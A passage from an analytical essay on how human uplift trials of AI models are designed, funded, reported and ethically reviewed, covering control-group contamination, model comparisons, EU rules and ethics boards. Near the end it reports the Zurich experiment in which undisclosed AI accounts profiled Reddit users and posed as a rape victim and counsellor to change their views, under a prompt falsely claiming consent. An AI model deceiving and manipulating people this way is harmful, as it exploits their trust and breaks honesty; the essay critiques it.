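If half the control group uses AI, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% requires about 1,200 people per group instead of nearly 300.

In a misuse study, contamination leads researchers to underestimate the danger, because it makes a model that helps attackers look less helpful than it is. The error may be larger than the formula predicts if people cheat mainly when AI would help them most. In METR's first trial, the researchers found three instances of cheating in 54 screen recordings, or about 6%. Cheating at that rate would shrink the measured difference by about 6% under the formula's assumption, and it could not turn a speed-up into a slowdown.

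### Keeping the control group away from AI

Researchers can give the control group devices that block AI sites, as Active Site did with laptops in its laboratory trial, or block those sites on the network. This works best in a supervised room, because participants at home can use AI on their phones. Supervision costs money and limits how long a study can last. Researchers also have to decide what counts as AI. METR banned code completion based on language models but allowed search engines, some of which use AI internally. A stricter ban would have reduced the control group's exposure to AI but made its working conditions less realistic.

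Monitoring catches some cheating that blocking misses, but someone has to review the evidence. METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, which covered only 29% of the developers' working time.

A cheaper method is an amnesty, in which researchers ask participants after the study whether they used AI and promise not to penalise them. Some people will still lie, so the answers give a minimum for c. The interviewees suggested excluding the data of people who confess, but that can create a new bias. If the keenest participants were the ones who cheated, excluding them weakens the control group while equally keen participants stay in the AI group, which makes the model look more helpful than it is.

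It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis and use the confessions to estimate c. If 20% of the control group used AI and the measured difference is 8 percentage points, dividing 8 by 0.8 gives an estimated effect of 10 points. This still assumes that control participants who used AI gained as much from it as the AI group did. It also widens the confidence interval, so an uncertainty of 12 points either way becomes 15.

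Researchers can reduce spillover between the groups by scheduling them at different times or recruiting people who don't know each other. Separate schedules make the study longer and can introduce other differences between the groups if the tools change between sessions. They also don't stop someone in the group without AI from using a chatbot alone.

Several interviewees preferred to give participants a reason to follow the rules. Another common aim is to reward success so that volunteers try as hard as a real attacker would, but a large prize for finishing the task also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Researchers could make payment depend on compliance, but they would then need a way to check it.

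One interviewee suggested using a company's staged release of a product, since the people who get it later can serve as a control group at little extra cost. This could work for studies of ordinary productivity, but it is less useful for studies of misuse, because attackers will not report their results and people waiting for one model can use another.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, also on LessWrong, proposes estimating how long each task would take a person without AI and measuring only the time with AI. For 50 tasks of about an hour each, this would cost roughly $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts. It saves money because nobody has to be paid to spend 80 hours doing a task by hand. But the result then depends on how accurate the estimates are. In METR's first trial, the correlation between the developers' forecasts and their actual times on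 tasks without AI was 0.59 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), even though they were forecasting their own work on familiar projects.

### Comparing an older model with a newer one

Researchers can avoid needing an AI-free group by giving everyone AI. *Cyborg evals* recommends comparing people who have the current model with people who have the next one. METR tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, which it published as an informal research note on 30 November 2026. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training) run faster.

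People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people working with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design solves two of the problems in METR's developer trials. Nobody has to give up AI, and because the researchers choose the task, participants can't withhold the tasks that AI helps with most. People assigned the older model could still contaminate the comparison if they can access the newer one, and the same formula then applies, with c as the share who switch. But people who already have a capable assistant have less reason to cheat than people who have none.

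Using a single optimisation task makes the pilot less realistic. METR had let developers choose their own tasks because researchers learned little about everyday work from the self-contained exercises in earlier trials. The pilot cannot show whether Fable 5 would speed up debugging, writing or experiment design by a similar amount.

The figure of 1.8 also compares only times, so it doesn't measure how much better the results were. Suppose people with an older model cut a script's running time by 50% in four hours and by only 52% in eight, since the easy improvements come early. If people with a newer model reach 52% in four hours, the speed-up is 2, even though their four-hour result is only two percentage points better. On a task where progress is steady, the same speed-up could reflect a much larger improvement.

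The design can no longer measure how much AI helps compared with having none. If speed is the outcome, the total effect is a product:

speed-up of new model over no AI = (speed-up of new over old) × (speed-up of old over no AI)

The pilot estimates only the first factor. If Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 gave no help, the total speedup is 1.8. If it slowed people to 80% of their unaided speed, the total is about 1.4. METR can't estimate the second factor from its earlier trials, because they used different tasks and models, and METR does not trust the data from the second trial.

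This may be tolerable for productivity research, since few developers are going back to working without AI, but it is a more serious loss for research on misuse. If nobody could complete a dangerous task unaided, but half of novices could with either the older or the newer model, a trial comparing the two models would find no uplift. That might correctly tell a company whether the new release adds to the danger, provided that attackers can already get the old model, but it would mislead a government asking how much danger AI has created.

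Small gains between models can also add up unnoticed, which one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem. If a developer flags a new model only when it makes people at least 1.5 times as successful as the last one did, five releases that each bring a 1.2-fold gain will go unflagged, even though together they make people about 2.5 times as successful.

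## Can a human study finish while its result still matters?

A trial measures the help people got from particular models, and newer models may replace those models before anyone can act on the result. Active Site's results appeared eight months after its participants started work. Righetti notes in the post for METR that four frontier models launched while the trial was running. Companies typically plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing its training, while the trial's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks.

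Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its latest upgrade on 9 November. There were four releases in between, so Anthropic released an upgrade every 33 days on average. A trial of Opus 4.8 on Active Site's timetable would report in late January 2027, at least five Anthropic releases later.

Some results stay useful longer than others. If a trial finds that a model makes novices much more capable, later models will probably help them at least as much, unless developers strengthen the safeguards. A finding of little or no help doesn't show how much a better model would help. The control group's results should also stay useful longer, because they measure how well novices do without AI, which experts used to disagree about. Righetti argues that this baseline will make a future gain of, say,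 15 percentage points easier to interpret.

### Money and staff

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The comparison somewhat favors trials, because developers can run a finished benchmark on every new model. Righetti responds that models beat the experts on most benchmarks within months, after which a high score no longer helps to rule out danger.

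Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so Righetti expects that letting participants use one more model would be simple. But if everyone can use every model, the trial can't show which one helped. Comparing models takes a separate group for each, which at the scale of Active Site's trial means about 75 more people per added model. Detecting a doubling of that trial's low success rate would take about 500 people in two groups. Even if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial of that size would cost about $6.2 million, which several companies could share.

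Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, especially people who can organise such complicated trials. Four people worked on this one for more than a year, designing and piloting tasks, getting ethics approval, recruiting participants and running the sessions. The post also advertises jobs at Active Site, so Righetti has a reason to stress the shortage, but the argument is sound. If each trial takes a team a year and a new one starts every six months, two teams must be working at all times. Later trials should be quicker because the methods now exist. Other questions, such as whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, will be harder to study because experts are harder to recruit and original research is harder to score.

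### When the model changes during the study

A chatbot can change while keeping the same name. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests while the team was preparing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Companies also change safety filters, hidden instructions and tools, often without announcing it.

A biology trial that used the public version of Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026 would have tested several different products. On 7 August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable still passed requests about virology and toxicology to another model, Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Opus 5 came out only in July, so an older Opus model would have answered those requests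 in June.

If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result averages the effects of the old and new versions. Suppose AI adds 4 percentage points to the success rate before an update and 16 points after it. A trial split evenly between the two periods would measure a gain of about 10 points, which describes neither version. If some participants get the update before others, people in the same group are using different products, and the trial no longer tests one well-defined treatment.

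Researchers can avoid this if the developer guarantees access to a fixed version, or "snapshot", for the whole study. But they then depend on the developer's cooperation, and the public may no longer use the version they test.

### Why a trial is hard to repeat

Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but a trial usually needs new participants because the old ones have already practised the task. Another interviewee pointed out that the new participants may be better at using AI than the old ones were. If the measured gain is 5 percentage points in one trial and 12 in the next, the extra 7 could come from a better model, more skilled users or chance.

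Anthropic has run into this problem with a trial in which people wrote virology procedures with a model's help. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an average of 5.6 critical failures per participant with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Differences between participants could also produce changes of this size, so the fall to 4.3 is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was more helpful than its two predecessors.

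Testing both models in the same trial, as METR did in its pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, removes this ambiguity. Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people and give them new models as they are released. But if a new model came out every month, a trial that enrolled 40 people a month, half of them with AI, would gather only about 20 users per model. It could reveal a trend over a year or two, but it would provide little evidence about any single release.

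### Regular trials as a check on faster tests

Righetti accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible, and proposes instead to run trials about twice a year, on several models together, and to use the results to check the automated tests that developers run on every model. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* supports a similar division of labour, ranking human uplift studies as the strongest evidence and placing automated tests in a separate tier.

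Suppose a trial finds that a model scoring 60 on a benchmark gives novices little help. Until the next trial, a developer could treat other models that score about 60 as similar. The result wouldn't cover a model that scored 80, so the developer would have to assume it might be dangerous.

This works only if the benchmark can still distinguish between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports VCT scores of 0.59 for Mythos 5 and 0.55 for Opus 5, compared with an expert average of 0.221. On an older version of the test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Because a technical update to the test can reverse the ranking, small differences in score can't show how much a model helps people. Two trials a year would also provide few points for comparison, and each would be imprecise if it were as small as Active Site's.

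The proposal also depends on releases being reversible. If a company runs a model on its own servers and a later trial finds that the model is dangerous, the company can tighten the safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Companies can also withdraw hosted models quickly. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. If a company instead publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people can keep their copies and remove the safeguards.

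A company can cut off future access to a model on its own servers, but anyone who has already obtained dangerous instructions still has them. The wait for a result could also be longer than "a few months". If a model were released just after one trial began, the next trial would start six months later. The laboratory work would then take two months and the analysis perhaps another, so the public could use the model for nine months before the result arrived.

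Righetti therefore wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them can take months. A company with strong safeguards in place could release a model without waiting for a trial, then use the result to decide whether to tighten or relax the safeguards.

### What developers do before a release

Anthropic already works partly this way. It later explained that it added safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic science education develop weapons. It has made the same cautious assumption about later models. A trial with novices would therefore be less likely to change a release decision, and the company has turned to whether a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of weapon.

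Anthropic still ran small human trials in the first half of 2026. The contents page of its card for Mythos Preview lists two, the virology trial and a "catastrophic biology scenario uplift trial". For Mythos 5, released in June, the company gave seven chemists with PhDs the model and three others only the internet, and outside experts graded their work. Anthropic reported significant uplift from the model. With groups this small, the two groups' results could hardly overlap if they were to provide good statistical evidence. Pairing each chemist who had the model with each who did not gives 21 pairs, and in a standard one-sided rank test, the chemist with the model would have to do better in at least 19 of them for a p-value below 0.05.

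In another exercise for the June card, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one, which Anthropic considered its strongest sign that the model could replace scarce expertise. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists for the September card, the plant-disease specialists did slightly better. Five or six pairs are too few to show whether anything had changed. Every pair had the model, so the exercise could test whether expertise still helped people who had AI, but not how much AI helped them. Graders estimated that the June plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested this.

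The September card covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Its human evidence on biological and chemical weapons consists of that exercise, expert ratings, and attempts by Anthropic's science fellows to design a dangerous agent. The results include no comparison with people working without the model. Three chemistry experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

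Anthropic says in the card that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This saves effort, but Anthropic must first use automated tests and expert judgement to decide which models those are. If the tests miss an improvement that matters to users, they also won't trigger the trial that could have revealed it.

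*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace world-leading weapons experts. It objects that the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts and that no third party checked it. The reviewers want Anthropic to consult more people. But they warn that slow human tests may become impractical as models improve, and they call for new automated tests.

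Anthropic tested manipulation on simulated people. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and partly because the test had become too easy to show differences between models.

Anthropic's practice may not be typical. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how thoroughly eight developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, draw out a model's abilities, but it does not establish whether the others test their models with people.

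### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" using methods suited to the model and the risk. The code mentions human uplift studies once, in a list of example methods that also includes benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations, but does not require companies to run them.

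A regulator could still argue that a benchmark alone is not state of the art for judging what novices can do with AI, particularly because the code requires internal and external validity. But the code's timing suits faster methods. Under the code, at least 20 business days, about four weeks, is appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations, whereas Active Site's laboratory sessions alone took twice as long.

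Even so, regular trials would fit the code quite well. Companies don't have to repeat earlier assessments that still apply to a new model, so one trial could inform several releases. They must also monitor models after release, and the code suggests supporting outside scientific studies as one way to do this.

### Missing methods and the STREAM standard

Readers often cannot tell from published human trials what happened in them. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that system cards often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned something in detail. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

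Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of a weapons-related task could help an attacker. But without the methods, readers can't tell whether a finding of "no significant uplift" means that the model is harmless, that the task was too hard for everyone or that the trial was too small.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Righetti is one of the authors. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

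- the threat that the test is relevant to
- how the developer built and scored the test
- how testers drew out the model's abilities
- how well the model did
- how well people did, or another point of comparison
- how the developer interpreted the results

A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets only the minimum. For example, if human experts provide the comparison, the report must give their number and qualifications to earn half a point, and must also describe how the developer recruited them to earn the full point.

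The last group of criteria bears most directly on release decisions. Developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, whether staff disagreed, and how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues include the last item because some teams have had only hours or days.

STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, so a poor test can still get a perfect score. Its criteria cover only benchmarks, though an appendix gives preliminary advice on human uplift studies. It recommends disclosing how researchers chose the task, how they defined "novice", what size of effect the study could detect, how they prevented contamination, what AI training people received and whether the model's safeguards were on. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) also covers the design and documentation of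 human uplift studies.

When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing its statement in the report. The value of that statement depends on what the body gets to see. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often receive limited access to models, limited information and little time.

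## What do ethics boards allow, and who has to ask them?

Whether researchers need an ethics board's permission depends mostly on who pays for the study and what they plan to do to the participants. The year of work behind Active Site's laboratory trial included getting ethics approval. Other teams test AI on people without asking a board, and some of them are allowed to.

### The American rule follows the money

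The main American law on the subject is the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal departments share. According to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), it covers human research that a federal department conducts, funds or regulates. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge, and a human subject as a living person about whom researchers collect information, for example by interacting with them. A trial that gives novices a chatbot and records how they do fits both definitions. But the rule doesn't apply if an AI company pays for the trial and no federal department supports or regulates it. The rule also doesn't count authorised operational work for defence or intelligence missions as research, so it may not cover some government testing.

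Where the rule applies, the ethics board must have at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and the university's officials cannot overrule a refusal.

Many universities review all their research on people, including privately funded studies, so a company that works with academics often gets a review through them. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the small Los Alamos laboratory trial, think formal review may not be required without federal money, but they recommend it anyway because it makes this kind of research more legitimate.

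Some researchers have no ethics board to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an independently funded study in which 121 people spent about 11 minutes each deciding what an AI assistant could do for them. Participants gave informed consent, but no ethics board reviewed the study. It seems unlikely to have harmed anyone, but an independent researcher with a riskier idea would also have no board to review it.

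Other researchers decide for themselves that their studies need no review. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) states that no board had to review the study because it used only questionnaires, "without any intervention on human participants". The American definition of an intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. Showing people AI-written arguments to see whether they change their minds seems to qualify. The study may have been outside American rules, or exempt for another reason. Still, researchers have an interest in avoiding review, which is a good reason for someone else to decide whether a study needs it.

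### When researchers may mislead people

Many of the Common Rule's requirements depend on whether a study poses only "minimal risk", meaning that the harm or discomfort researchers expect is no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. A short chat with a persuasive bot probably meets this standard, since most people see advertising every day. The standard is awkward for AI research because its protection could weaken as the danger grows. If manipulative chatbots become common, a test with one will add less to the risks people already face in daily life.

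Two parts of the rule matter most for studies that hide something from participants. One is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. The researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples are mild, such as playing an online game or solving puzzles in a noisy room. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, justifies the exemption on the grounds that a board's review would add little protection when the risk is low and people have agreed in advance.

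The exemption covers deception about a study's nature or purpose only if participants agree beforehand to being unaware of it or misled about it. They need to know that they may be deceived, but they don't need to know how.

The other is a waiver of consent, where a board lets researchers leave out some or all of the usual information, or skip consent. The table compares the two.

| | Benign-intervention exemption | Waiver of consent |
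|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Adults who agree in advance | People who have not given full consent, or any |
| Risk | Brief and harmless, no significant lasting effect likely | No more than minimal |
| Deception | Only if people agree to it in advance | Possible, if the study could not practicably run without the waiver |
| Effect on rights and welfare | No separate test | Must not be adverse |
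| Explanation afterwards | Not a condition | Required "whenever appropriate" |
| Role of the board | A limited review at most | Must find and document that every condition holds |

Debriefing is therefore less of a legal duty than people assume. The exemption does not mention it, and the waiver leaves room for judgement. Debriefing has nevertheless become a common safeguard in AI persuasion research, and often the main one.

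*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that an ethics board may exempt a study in which an AI argues for conspiracy theories when participants are warned beforehand and debriefed afterwards. The board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) judged all four experiments exempt. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent statement warned them that information in the study might be inaccurate. A lasting effect is unlikely if the compulsory corrective debriefing works, so the ethical case for such a study depends partly on whether it does, which researchers should check.

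In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an AI with a hidden incentive advised people about an invented everyday situation. In the consent form, the researchers warned of "mild persuasive language" and said they would hold back some details until the end to keep the results valid. They then revealed the incentive, asked people how wrong they thought it was, and explained the whole study. A strict board might want plainer wording, because people who agree to wait for details haven't quite agreed to be misled.

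Researchers can also hide whether a persuader is a person or an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) disclosed this to participants only in the debriefing, where applicable. The debriefing also gave the correct answers to the quiz questions the persuaders had argued about, except for questions about future events.

Partial notice can work outside the laboratory too. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a test in which AI-written papers went through peer review at a workshop of a large machine-learning conference. The organisers cooperated, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the plan. Reviewers knew that AI had written a small number of the submissions but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any that might be AI-written. The researchers withdrew all the AI papers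 afterwards. The warning may have made reviewers more suspicious than usual.

### Boards inside companies

Private research can fall outside the official system, so some organisations have set up their own boards. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists programmes at Microsoft Research, from 2013, and Google DeepMind, from 2019.

Google DeepMind's current board is the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, or HuBREC. It is internal to the company, but independent academics chair it. The committee approved *Tailored to you* (2026), a study that followed people over repeated conversations to see how personalised AI affects what they disclose and whose advice they take. It also supervised the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

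Some people in those experiments thought they were testing an investment platform or a health service. Others believed the researchers were working with local charities, and could donate part of their bonus to one. The charities, investment funds and food supplements were all fictitious, and in the policy experiments participants could not leave the browser window to check. At the end, they watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. The quiz is a sensible addition because people who want to collect their payment may click through a debriefing without reading it, but it can only show that they understood the explanation.

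Akbulut and colleagues think it would be indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they measured small stand-ins for it. In the American policy experiment, participants could give away at most a $3 bonus. Their willingness to part with $3 is some evidence of influence, but much weaker evidence that the same model could talk someone out of their savings. No responsible board would allow researchers to test that directly.

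Independent chairs make it harder for a company to approve its own studies without proper review. How much harder depends on who appoints the board's members and whether they can stop a study the company wants, since the Common Rule does not give them that power over purely private research. A company could build trust by publishing how many proposals its board has rejected or changed.

Having no ethics board can be a bigger obstacle than having a strict one. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, asking them to rate how much various barriers had affected their research on people, from 0 (no impact) to 4. Ethics compliance averaged 1.0, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. Technical researchers, who did less of this research than their sociotechnical colleagues, rated ethics compliance higher,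 at 1.6.

About 71% of the sample worked in universities, which normally have an ethics board. In interviews with 17 of the researchers, people from companies and non-profits said that not having a board was an obstacle, especially for high-risk work. A manager at one non-profit gets around this by paying for student fellowships at universities, which can review the research. The low average may also leave out studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

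Britain also has official research ethics committees, and British studies can go through several reviews. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had approval from a university committee at Oxford, MIT's board, and the internal "Research Assurance board" of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI for danger. In Switzerland, a university committee's opinion may be only advisory, as the Zurich case below shows.

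### Who protects everyone else?

Ethics boards mainly protect participants. In a trial of whether AI helps people do something dangerous, the participants may be safe while people outside the trial bear the risk. The researchers might teach a participant a skill that he later misuses, or give him a model with its safeguards turned off.

Active Site's trial had both features in a mild form, since novices practised virology techniques with harmless materials and used models without the usual biology filters. A trial like that could not use the exemption for benign interventions, which must be brief and may collect data only from people's answers or recordings of them. This trial lasted eight weeks and used samples from participants' laboratory work. Any board with jurisdiction would have to review it properly.

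Even then, the board might not consider the danger to the public. The text published by eCFR says boards should leave the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" out of the risks they weigh, and gives effects on public policy as an example. This makes sense for most research. A board should not block a study of drug laws, for instance, because its members dislike where the results might lead. For a weapons-related trial, though, the main worry is what people later do with the knowledge.

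The wording leaves room to argue that a participant's new skill is a direct product of the trial and not "knowledge gained in the research", so a board may consider it after all. But five people chosen to protect volunteers are not necessarily competent to judge what makes a virus easier to build, so an ethics board's approval should not count as evidence that a trial is safe for the public. Establishing that requires a separate security review by people who know the field.

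Researchers can also lower the risk by using harmless materials, keeping the unfiltered model on supervised computers, and screening out applicants who seem dangerous. All of these measures make the trial less like the situation it is meant to represent. Screening does so most directly, because it removes the people whose behaviour matters.

### The people left out

Researchers who study harm to users are least likely to recruit the people most likely to be hurt, such as children or people in a mental-health crisis.

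The Common Rule allows research on vulnerable people but requires additional safeguards for groups such as children and people with impaired decision-making capacity. The exemption for benign interventions covers only adults. Many surveys of adults are also exempt, but surveys of children are not. Most teams recruit healthy adults through a crowdwork platform because it is quicker, cheaper and easier to defend. Akbulut and colleagues leave manipulation that exploits vulnerable people to future work, along with mental health, companionship and romance.

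A trial that screens out the people at risk can miss a serious harm. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users are in crisis, and the chatbot does serious harm to one in ten of them but to nobody else. That is one user in 1,000, or a million people among a billion users. A trial without anyone in crisis would find no harm, even with 300,000 participants.

Including people in crisis in proportion to their numbers would not help much. In a trial of 3,000 people, about 30 would be in crisis, and about three would come to serious harm if the researchers did not intervene. There is a 5% chance that nobody would be seriously harmed, and the trial would then look reassuring.

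No board should approve an experiment that exposes people in crisis to a chatbot that might harm them. Yet the same people can use the chatbot at home, with no consent form and nobody watching for signs of trouble. Excluding them from studies protects them from harm during the research, but it also means they use a product that nobody has tested on people like them.

Under the rule, boards must also ensure that participants are selected fairly, which is an argument against excluding a group from research that could help it. A more acceptable trial would give everyone the usual chatbot and half of them an extra protection, such as a prompt referral to a human counsellor. If the protection works, taking part makes people safer than they would otherwise be. Researchers can also study the records of people who used a chatbot outside a study and agreed to share them, although those who were harmed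 most may be unable to agree. Testing with simulated users can spare real people the harm, but researchers still have to check whether the simulated users respond as a person in crisis would.

### What the Zurich researchers did

A Facebook study used to be the standard example of an online experiment on people who had not agreed to it. For one week in 2012, the company changed users' news feeds to test whether seeing more positive or negative posts would affect what they wrote, and found a slight effect. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* puts the number of altered feeds at more than 689,000. People were furious when the results came out in 2014. Defenders said at the time that the study complied with Facebook's data policy, but accepting a website's terms does not meet the Common Rule's description of informed consent, which includes an explanation of the purpose,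 procedure and foreseeable risks.

Ten years later, researchers linked to the University of Zurich went further by running an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that shifts their view.

The researchers gave an account of the project in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI to reply to posts without telling anyone. They first filtered out posts that required knowledge of recent events, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply:

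- generic, from models that saw only the post
- personalised, from models that also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments
- community-aligned, from a model trained on past comments that had earned a delta

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and the account posted it after a delay of around 15 minutes.

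Many of the replies included an invented life story. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the announcement that told members about the experiment, lists AI accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed their release, and found that 43% claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity. They labelled the comments with a language model and found no systematic errors in the 100 identity labels they checked themselves.

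The instructions to the profiling model also included a lie. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes a prompt saying that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy because the users had given informed consent, though none of them had.

The human check does not seem to have been strict. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes an account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, although the researchers maintained that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions".

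### Advice without power

The researchers wrote in their abstract that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers informed nobody until afterwards, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The committee could not stop them because its opinions are not legally binding.

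According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on people's values, which the committee had considered, to personalised ones without going back to the committee. An American ethics board reviews changes to a study before they take effect, except in an emergency.

Responsibility is in dispute. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the proposal came before the committee in April 2024 as one of four studies. The lead researcher left the university that September and, according to the university, started the experiment only afterwards. The university concluded that the researchers alone were responsible. If that is right, another gap in oversight is that researchers can get a committee's opinion and then run the study somewhere nobody supervises them.

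The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, then told the members on 26 April. The committee answered that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It considered the risks minimal and the insights important, and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also lacked the authority to suppress them. It promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

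Reddit banned all the accounts. It had caught 21 of the 34 before the researchers disclosed them, according to Pursuit. The company's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

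An American board could have refused the study, if it had jurisdiction. The study could not have qualified for the exemption for benign interventions because nobody had agreed to take part. To waive consent, the board would have had to find that the risk was minimal and that the deception did not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. The first finding is arguable, as the Zurich committee's own view shows. The second is hard to defend when an AI profiles someone's ethnicity and politics and then poses as a rape victim to win an argument with them.

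### How good was the result?

The abstract reports that the AI replies were highly successful. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for comments by people. But two features of the analysis make the comparison with people unreliable.

The first is missing posts. The AI accounts had replied to 1,061 posts by the time of the abstract, but the researchers dropped the 55% that had since disappeared from the forum and analysed only the remaining 478. If authors who were unmoved by the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts make the AI look more persuasive than it was.

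The most pessimistic assumption is that none of the 583 missing posts produced a delta. If they were spread evenly over the three groups, each success rate would be multiplied by 478/1,061, or 0.45.

| Kind of reply | Reported success rate | Ratio to people's 2.7% | Rate if missing posts all count as failures | Ratio to people's 2.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 6.7 | 8.1% | 3.0 |
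| Generic | 16.8% | 6.2 | 7.6% | 2.8 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 3.3 | 4.1% | 1.5 |

So the missing posts could account for more than half of the AI's apparent advantage, but not all of it. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 comments across the whole experiment, a similar rate of 7.7%.

The human baseline is the more serious problem. The researchers randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of AI reply, but they did not randomize whether a post received an AI or a human reply. The 2.7% is an average over ordinary direct replies on the forum, including careless ones, while each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts. The AI also skipped posts about recent events, which may be harder or easier to argue about. Some of the "human" comments may have come from people who used AI, which would make the baseline too high.

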